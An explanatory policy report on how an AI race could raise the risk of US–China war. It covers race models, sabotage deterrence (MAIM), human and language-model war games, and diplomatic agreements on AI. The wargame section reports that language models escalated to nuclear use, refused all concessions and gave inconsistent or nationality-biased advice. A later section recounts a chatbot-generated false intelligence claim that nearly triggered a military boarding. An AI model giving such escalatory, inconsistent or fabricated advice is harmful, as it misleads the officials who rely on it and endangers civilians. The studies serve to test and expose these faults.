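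The leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Halving enmity to 0.25 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Doubling the lead to 0.4 has the same effect. The formula gives a reason to want better relations between great powers even if they would never have gone to war. It also gives some support for wanting one's own country to race further ahead, although the bargaining example suggests that a large lead could frighten a rival into attacking.

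Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, so transparency may not reduce the risk. If each country's capability could be anywhere between 0 and 0.6, the average lead is 0.2. With enmity at 0.5 and neither country knowing its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If both capabilities are public, the average chance rises to about 60 percent, because countries choose less safety when they know the race is close.

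The model makes the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, each increment of safety slows development by the same amount, and the countries can't make a deal. But some safety work makes AI more useful, since customers and generals both want systems that do what they are told. Nobody has measured enmity, which the model puts on a scale from 0 to 1. The model shows how tension could raise the risk from AI, but gives no basis for estimating what share of that risk tension causes.

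Competition between companies may account for much of the AI race. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that AI companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up with each other. Friendlier relations between Washington and Beijing wouldn't stop two American companies from racing. Kreps disagrees with Brundage about speed. She thinks the most dangerous period is when nobody knows how far anyone has got, so a faster and more open race could be safer.

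RAND's analysts have also treated the race as a game between two governments. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon compare it to a dilemma in which each country speeds up whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both slowed down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding shared dangers to the game, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. But shared danger isn't always enough, since the teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model raced even though a disaster would hurt everyone.

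In "The Manhattan Trap", Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of both great power conflict and losing control of AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. If superintelligence would bring decisive power, a government has a strong reason to race for it, but its rival has an equally strong reason to stop it by force.

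### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage could make AI competition more stable. It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, first perhaps by secretly corrupting a model's training and in the extreme by destroying data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to seize a monopoly. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

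MAIM addresses the commitment problem. In the worked example, China attacked because the United States couldn't credibly promise how it would use its future power. Under MAIM, China wouldn't need that promise, because it could stop the shift in power with much smaller losses than a war would bring. This works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore want governments to avoid hardening them in ways that look like a serious escalation. They also recommend agreed steps of escalation, continuing talks about red lines, and inspections of data centres.

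The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state following MAIM acts before its rival has done anything to it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang blurred this distinction when they wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that a dangerous AI project should "provoke retaliation". Hendrycks and Khoja later said that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation.

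Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Mazarr doubts that intelligence about another country's AI would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They add that capable states can already get past the lax security at most AI companies, and that inspections could improve visibility further. They are right that the problem would exist anyway, but a false alarm does more damage if both countries already have a policy of acting on one.

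Hendrycks and Khoja name a red line, an "intelligence recursion," in which large numbers of AI systems design their successors through fully autonomous research. David Abecassis objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect the process to take months to years. Delaney argues that a country could add computing power and automation gradually, without ever taking a step dramatic enough to trigger an attack.

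They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. The United States has hinted that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating the attack would have to be. The comparison is limited because an increase in the share of research done by AI is not obvious to everyone when it happens, as a blackout across a continent would be.

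The most serious disagreement is about escalation. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had also examined whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses it, just as it would if its rival sabotaged it, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

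Hendrycks and Khoja reply that modern data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, and that the supply of the best chips is fragile. They concede that a determined state might race despite the threat of sabotage, but argue that sabotage would still slow it down, steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is weaker than claiming that the threat would deter racing, and it implies that the attacks might happen.

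Delaney criticised the idea with Peter Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* and later put rough probabilities on it. He gives 70 percent to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives 60 percent to it taking action that delays American AI by at least six months, and then 60 percent to the United States backing down. Multiplied together, these give a 25 percent chance that all three happen. There is also a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down, or about two dangerous confrontations for every three successes. These are one person's guesses, but he is fairly sympathetic to the argument.

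Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make their societies and data centres harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience. A well-protected project gives a rival less reason to attack. But a desperate rival that can no longer hack a project may attack it with missiles instead, so Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity. Someone who accepts Fearon's view of nuclear weapons has little reason to expect such desperation and should prefer resilience.

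### Wars that need no AI

Leaving AI aside, 80,000 Hours explains the risk of war using five causes from the economist Chris Blattman: leaders who don't suffer the harms of war, goals like honour or revenge, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperception. Several apply to Taiwan. The island has valuable technology industries, but China also sees it as a matter of territorial integrity and past injustice, while the United States sees it as a test of democratic ideals and of its reputation for defending its friends. Such concerns are hard to settle by giving each side a share.

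The United States and China also have a commitment problem that predates the AI race. China's economy has been growing faster than America's, so a deal that looks fair today may look unbalanced later. But this shift in power takes decades, and in the worked example a slow shift made war much less attractive. AI would add to the risk by speeding up the shift.

Russia's economy is only about a fifth the size of America's, even after adjusting for prices, so it is not overtaking the United States. 80,000 Hours attributes the danger from Russia to its highly centralised government and to Vladimir Putin's wish to restore the country's standing, which he has mentioned in connection with the invasion of Ukraine. Russian officials have repeatedly refused to rule out using nuclear weapons. China and India fought a war over their border in 1962, and a clash there in 2020 killed soldiers on both sides.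 By one count, 88 percent of the wars between 1816 and 1980 began between neighbours.

Accidents could also lead to war. In 1962 an American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and faulty computers and satellites have caused false nuclear alarms. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars don't start by accident, and 80,000 Hours agrees that most haven't. An accident is more likely to start a crisis in which leaders choose to fight. Nuclear weapons give leaders much less time to decide than their predecessors had, so the historical record may be too reassuring.

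Crisis communication helps with nearly all of these dangers. Leaders need a working hotline whether a crisis starts with a lost aircraft, a collision near Taiwan or a data centre that fails for no obvious reason. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike also help in both kinds of crisis, because they limit how much power a rival can gain from AI and give leaders less reason to strike first. Better overall relations would make war less likely and reduce the enmity that drives the race model, but Clare thinks they are much harder to achieve than progress on a specific risk.

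Other remedies deal only with AI, such as checking how countries use their advanced chips, agreeing on limits to automated AI research and protecting data centres. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think ordinary arms control would fail because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to see a country's secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that keep military and civilian AI visibly distinct. Technical safety research would make a disaster less likely whoever wins the race, but it wouldn't remove the motive for a preventive attack. A rival might even find an AI system more threatening if it reliably did what its owners wanted.

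Delaney thinks that attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. A funder that cares only about AI therefore has a reason to support a dialogue on Taiwan, even if the dialogue doesn't cover AI. By contrast, marking the border between China and India or negotiating a lasting peace between Russia and Ukraine would do little about AI.

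## What war games and simulated crises have found

The bargaining and race models describe what a calculating government would do. Researchers have also put people, and more recently AI systems, into invented crises to see what they choose. In some of these games, people play governments and companies racing to build advanced AI, which bears directly on whether such a race could lead to war. In others, language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) make the decisions, usually in a crisis that has nothing to do with AI. Those experiments concern the danger of relying on AI for military advice, rather than the race that longtermists mostly write about.

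### Racing for AI in Intelligence Rising

The fullest record of people playing out an AI race comes from a game called Intelligence Rising. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players split into four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years. The teams all choose their policies and research at the same time, and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, partly by rolling dice. The research leads towards AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system must roll dice to determine whether it is safe.

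Most games had 8 to 12 players, although the five at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60. In at least ten games most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to. They knew the subject well, but probably few knew China well. Eight games were held online, and all but one of the rest took place in Europe or the United States. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so the players' portrayals of the Chinese leadership may be unreliable.

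Gruetzemacher and colleagues mostly report how often things happened in words:

| What players did | How often |
|---|---|
| Stole AI models or research secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| Attacked to stop the leading team from getting the most advanced AI | "Quite a few" games |
| Seized Taiwan's chip factories, as China | About a third of the most recent games |
| Used nuclear weapons | "A few" games |
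| Agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly | Few games, usually with at least one side cheating |
| Delayed deploying the most advanced AI because it might be unsafe | Never |

The last row is striking because the facilitators offered nearly every team that choice, and many of the players were worried about AI safety in real life.

Games went better when the governments cooperated early, or paused AI development before reaching the most advanced level. Talks that began near the end usually failed. The facilitators came to think it was critical for each side to promise that, if it won the race, it would leave the other's political system alone. The United States couldn't make this promise credibly in the bargaining example, and the facilitators had no good answer to how anyone would enforce it.

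The attacks came from the team that was behind. This fits the fear that a country losing the race might strike first, though Burdette and Demelash thought a leader protecting its monopoly was the more likely attacker. But the game stopped soon after the attack, so a player who started a war never had to govern a bombed country. That makes attacking look much more attractive than it would be in reality.

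The rules also made trouble more likely. The designers made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality, and had companies race ahead unless governments acted. In some games with a treaty, the facilitator privately asked each team whether it wanted to comply or cheat. That is a reasonable way to test a treaty, but it also reminds players that cheating is an option. The facilitators had filled in report forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the record depends on their memories, and a phrase like "quite a few" could mean six games or twenty.

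Intelligence Rising was partly meant to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. Running it seems to have made its organizers much more concerned about a direct military conflict over AI. Players included staff of AI companies and think tanks, and the Long Term Future Fund, a longtermist grantmaker, initially paid for the research. The games may have helped to spread the idea of a war over AI among the people who later argued for it. If so, those people's opinions are not evidence independent of the games.

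### RAND's imaginary cabinet meetings

In RAND's shorter "Day After AGI" exercises, players act as senior officials of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND said his team had run 52 of these two-hour sessions by autumn 2025, using nine scenarios. The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

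*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the scenario closest to an AI race. The players first learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then an American company announces that it has already reached AGI and wants government help.

The players all received the same news but disagreed about what to do. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about unsafe AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. This supports Mueller's point that beliefs about AGI may matter more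 than the technology. The players wanted the government to be able to check claims about AGI quickly.

But all the players were on the American side, with no Chinese team to retaliate if they recommended sabotaging the Chinese programme. The exercise therefore can't show whether a crisis would escalate, though it is better evidence of how an argument in Washington might go.

Other RAND scenarios have little to do with great power war. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus made with the help of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Proposals from the virus exercises included better biological surveillance, and those from the cyberattack exercises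 included more resilient infrastructure. Both would be useful whether or not the United States and China were on good terms.

Girven describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and it would be hard to predict the risk of war from them. Every session begins after something has already gone wrong, so the results don't show how likely a crisis is in the first place. Suppose that 30 percent of games about some crisis ended in war, and that the players behaved exactly as real leaders would. The crisis would add only 3 percentage points to the risk of war if it had a 10 percent chance of happening, and 0.3 points if it had a 1 percent chance.

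The games also lack a comparison group. Testing whether an AI race makes war more likely would require running the same dispute over Taiwan many times, half with the race and half without it. Neither RAND nor the Intelligence Rising team reports doing this. Their games are useful for finding paths to war that nobody had thought of and for hearing why players took them.

### Giving the decision to a language model

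Researchers can run a language model through a simulated crisis thousands of times, which in principle avoids the problem of small samples. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), had five models act for invented countries and scored how far their actions escalated the conflict. All five escalated in some form, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

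The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same imagined crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. This is the most useful comparison in the early work because it included people. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, describes the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that they can be more aggressive. Both report that changes to the scenario affected the models' choices.

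Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran a much more elaborate simulation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, against each other and copies of themselves, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

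At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent (once, by choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent (twice, by accident) |

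The game itself introduced the accidents. Once a model had started to make nuclear threats, each move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming an action one to three steps more severe, and only the side that made the move knew the escalation was unintended. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a lesser action that an accident then escalated. Some of the tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental, since moving nuclear weapons forward was only three steps below firing one.

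No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time. Payne concludes that the taboo against using nuclear weapons didn't restrain the models.

That conclusion depends a lot on Payne's rules. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game, so a model that refused to escalate would usually have lost. Threats of a strategic attack counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to want one used. Every game had a winner, including the ones with an all-out nuclear attack. In Fearon's account of deterrence, the attacker's cities would be destroyed too, and no amount of territory would make up for that.

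The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate." In another, they read that the nation could lose its independence and that all options must be considered.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference to GPT-5.2. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won six of eight with a deadline. However, the games with deadlines also used different stories, including the two just described, and Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two effects. Human players in Intelligence Rising also tended to fight near the end. Real leaders don't have a last turn, but a government convinced that its rival was months from decisive AI might feel as if it did. Nobody has directly tested this possible link between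 the two kinds of game.

Payne also cautions that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all of his findings. For example, Claude never chose all-out war in 14 appearances, but a model that chose it one time in six would still have about an 8 percent chance of never choosing it in 14.

### Ninety-five percent or under two percent

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, got a very different result. They gave eight models 151 short scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and some of the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

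Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, but threatened it in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the gap between 2 and 95 percent.

Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, which averaged about 31 decisions each, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98^31, or 47 percent. Small risks would also add up quickly for human leaders in a long crisis. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's scoring and scenarios, and from having an opponent who escalates in return, which Jensen and colleagues did not include.

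The models' answers also varied between runs. In the escalation scenarios, all five runs of a question gave the same answer only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

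Multiple choice also distorts the answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models picked it 19 percent of the time. They often tried to combine options or attach conditions, as a real adviser probably would.

The language of the question can also change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a fixed history of nine escalating rounds and asked only for the tenth and last move. According to Jensen and colleagues' review of earlier work, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

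The problem persists in newer models. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery, which would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5, from the same company, didn't show this pattern. A government that tested one version and then installed another could get quite different advice.

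### What the models can stand in for

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, or that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The rules of the game could also be the cause, and this would be the easiest explanation to test. Someone could rerun Payne's tournament with a rule that both sides lose if either launches an all-out attack.

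Until somebody explains it, the results are weak evidence of how human leaders would behave. Payne thinks models could become a powerful tool for studying crises if researchers first check them against human decisions. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a model that imitated human decisions would capture how strange people are. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, sees another problem when a language model also referees the game, because it then decides both what a country attempts and whether the attempt succeeds. Matlin would use such games to look for faults in the models, and would keep the results out of military planning unless someone showed they were safe to rely on.

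The experiments are quite convincing for that narrower purpose. A model that answers differently about nuclear threats when someone repeats the question is a bad adviser, whatever the true risk of war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions, so the practical danger is that a model influences the person who decides. Neither Payne's experiments nor those of Jensen and colleagues included such a person. Jensen and colleagues want future studies to put the same scenarios to human experts and to examine how people and models work together, which would help show whether an official with an AI adviser is more likely to escalate than one without.

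## What US–China talks on AI and nuclear risk have produced

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi reportedly reached a similar agreement about military decisions in general. Funders of unofficial dialogues hope that years of quiet meetings between experts help bring about such agreements. A dialogue deserves credit only if its participants had the idea before the officials did and got it to someone who could use it, and even then the governments might have agreed without the dialogue.

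### What Pugwash and Dartmouth achieved

Supporters of Track II most often cite the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. In the early 1960s, the United States wanted to send inspectors to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, because an underground explosion can look like an earthquake, but the Soviet Union objected. Scientists at Pugwash instead suggested "black boxes", seismic detectors that would need no inspectors. Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission both credited Pugwash with a breakthrough, according to Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a paper for people who fund such talks.

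The governments never used the boxes, because the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal and they no longer needed to detect them. The idea may still have helped by getting the negotiations moving, as Founders Pledge argues. But the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both leaders the autumn before, which gave them a strong reason to agree on something.

The Dartmouth Conferences, which began in 1960, brought together prominent American and Soviet citizens rather than scientists. One was meeting in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis, and the delegates decided to continue. The conferences' American founder, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, later carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev about the test ban. His work was a more direct contribution than the black boxes, but it depended on one man whom both leaders were willing to see, which a funder can't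 easily arrange.

Sceptics argue that talks like these follow political will rather than create it. The Soviet case supports this view. Moderates in Moscow relied on foreign contacts for even basic facts about the military balance, which Soviet officials kept secret, but they won their policy debates only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to hear them. Supporters reply that a leader like Gorbachev can use only ideas that somebody has already worked out. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista adds that Soviet centralisation helped, because once an idea reached the general secretary, he could adopt it over the objections of the whole military bureaucracy. Power in China is similarly concentrated, though nobody knows how far the comparison holds.

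Henry Kissinger attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s and learned there how badly the Soviet Union and China were getting on, a few years before he helped Nixon open relations with Beijing. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge paper, thinks Kissinger might well have done the same without Pugwash. Ruhl also says that self-promotion makes some claims about Track II hard to judge.

One of the few attempts to measure the effect, by Tobias Böhmelt, suggests that official mediation is about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks support it. Ruhl calls this weak evidence. The same ratio could appear even if unofficial talks had no effect, if their organisers preferred disputes that were ready to be settled. In a hypothetical case, 60 percent of ready disputes end in agreement, compared with 40 percent of others. If three-quarters of the disputes with unofficial talks are ready, but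 only a quarter of those without, the success rates will be 55 and 45 percent, a ratio of about 1.2.

Founders Pledge, which has funded many dialogues, justifies them less by such statistics than by their cost. A session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000 and can inform advisers to two or three governments about a neglected danger at the same time. Foreign donors have hardly any other way to reach such advisers in China. This is a reasonable argument for trying dialogues, but it provides little evidence of how often they succeed.

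### Unofficial talks with China

The best example of Track II (unofficial) dialogue between the United States and China concerns a war scare in 2020, not AI. Parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who worked at the Defense Department at the time told Ruhl that Chinese officials raised this fear in unofficial dialogues. Word reached the department's leaders, who used the official defence hotline to tell their counterparts that no attack was coming.

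If this account is right, a few dialogues helped calm a dangerous misunderstanding between two nuclear powers. But it comes from one anonymous person. In *Peril*, Bob Woodward and Robert Costa traced the best-known of these calls, by General Mark Milley, to intelligence reports. The two accounts could both be true, because intelligence officers also learn from dialogues, but Milley might have called even if the dialogues hadn't taken place.

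Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue with China also produced information rather than an agreement. In 2024, at its first in-person meeting in five years, the Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. David Santoro, who organised the American side, told Reuters that the delegates were convinced China could win a conventional war over the island. That conviction makes the promise more believable but less reassuring, because a government that expects to win without nuclear weapons may be more willing to fight. An American official would want to know both things, but neither can be taken on trust, as Founders Pledge points out, and a dialogue can also easily be used to spread false information.

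The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on military AI since 2019. They have worked on shared definitions of terms such as "autonomy". At a United Nations meeting in 2018, China defined lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few existing or planned weapons fit that description. The United States counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention, so the two governments could understand a ban on "autonomous weapons" quite differently. Founders Pledge says that the work on definitions may influence official talks, and a stronger claim would be hard to support.

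INHR, the organisation that Founders Pledge paid to hold talks on advanced AI, has also met the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association to discuss how AI could help someone make biological weapons. A former American official who took part told the news site DefenseScoop that he assumed the Chinese side had sent somebody to collect intelligence. He didn't mind, because a spy's report would reach the Chinese government quickly. He and other former officials also brief their old colleagues in Washington, sometimes informally. Information from the talks could therefore plausibly reach both governments, but Founders Pledge names no agreement that resulted from them.

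The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meant for a wider audience. Leading scientists from China and the West have met at Ditchley Park in England, in Beijing and in Venice, and published a statement each time. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two of the Chinese signatories, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, have considerable influence in the Chinese system, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

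In 2025 a Chinese standards committee published a framework that covers loss of control over AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The scientists' statements may have helped to get loss of control included, though Chinese experts could have reached the same view by following the research. The statements have had less influence in Washington. Asia Society reports that American officials, including those who test AI models, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. It describes Concordia AI, which Brian Tse founded and runs, as the most active unofficial link between the two countries' safety researchers.

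### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to start an official intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. The two governments held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the State Department's office for emerging technology, and the Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. They discussed the risks of AI and how to govern it, but published no joint statement. The dialogue did not continue under the next US president.

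Asia Society blames the limited results of the Geneva talks mainly on who took part. Generalist diplomats staffed the talks, and neither delegation came from an institution with both the skill to assess advanced AI models and the power to do anything about them. Asia Society says support from leaders alone creates "a channel, not a process". This explanation is a useful correction to the sceptics, because the talks had both leaders' political support and still led to very little.

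The collapse also lends some support to the idea that unofficial talks are a hedge against elections, because the Brookings dialogue continued. In 2025, Founders Pledge paid for Brookings and the more conservative Hoover Institution to jointly brief officials in the new administration. But nothing in the later agreements can be confidently traced to those briefings.

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. As late as mid-2026, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

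The statement required little change from either country. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, and neither country is known to have planned otherwise. The statement includes no way to check compliance and does nothing to stop a leader from relying on an AI model's advice.

In July 2024, China suspended official arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. Four months later, Xi agreed to a sentence about nuclear use. The two governments could still address nuclear weapons when discussing military AI, without discussing how many each of them had.

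Experts in the Brookings dialogue and elsewhere had worked on human control of weapons for years, but the idea was also in the American policy review, and American diplomats could have taken it from there. The unofficial talks perhaps made it easier for Chinese officials to accept wording they had heard before, but it is hard to credit the talks with more than that.

### Three summits in 2026

In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China announced the agreement as an outcome of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement at first. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for the first such talks of Trump's presidency.

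The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American team. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the Chinese text, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

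The governments left the rules for using the incident channel for later. It wasn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in November Bessent still described the two countries as setting up the channel, which he said was meant to let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident.

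A near miss may have influenced the agreement. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, retells a CNN report about the war between the United States and Iran. In the spring of 2026, an American military intelligence analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The resulting report contained a false claim that the ship was taking nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and saw the claim was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

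CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before the trade teams met, and Huxiu suggests that the story led to the meeting. Neither government has linked the two. The story can't explain the AI dialogue, which Trump and Xi had already agreed on in May. It could have made the incident channel more attractive, though American officials may have known about the ship for months.

The case also weakens the argument for a hotline that covers only AI. The Americans preparing to board the ship believed the report, so they did not know there was an AI incident to tell China about. A careful analyst prevented the mistake. If the troops had gone aboard, Chinese commanders would have seen an armed boarding by the American military and would have needed to speak to American commanders. The less publicised military memorandum deals with that situation more directly.

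Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

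Some warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a human would react too slowly. A rule about every military decision would forbid this, while a rule about major operations would not. No written statement after the talks contained the agreement, so nobody outside the two governments can tell which version the leaders had in mind, or whether Xi would describe it as Bessent did. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

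| Agreement | Subject | Evidence for it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control of nuclear use | Published account of the meeting | AI may still advise the person who decides |
| Trump and Xi, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Matching texts from both governments | Nobody has said which incidents count |
| The two armed forces, September 2026 | Crisis communication | Chinese text promising a memorandum | Promised, with no published terms |
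| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account | Unclear scope and no written text |

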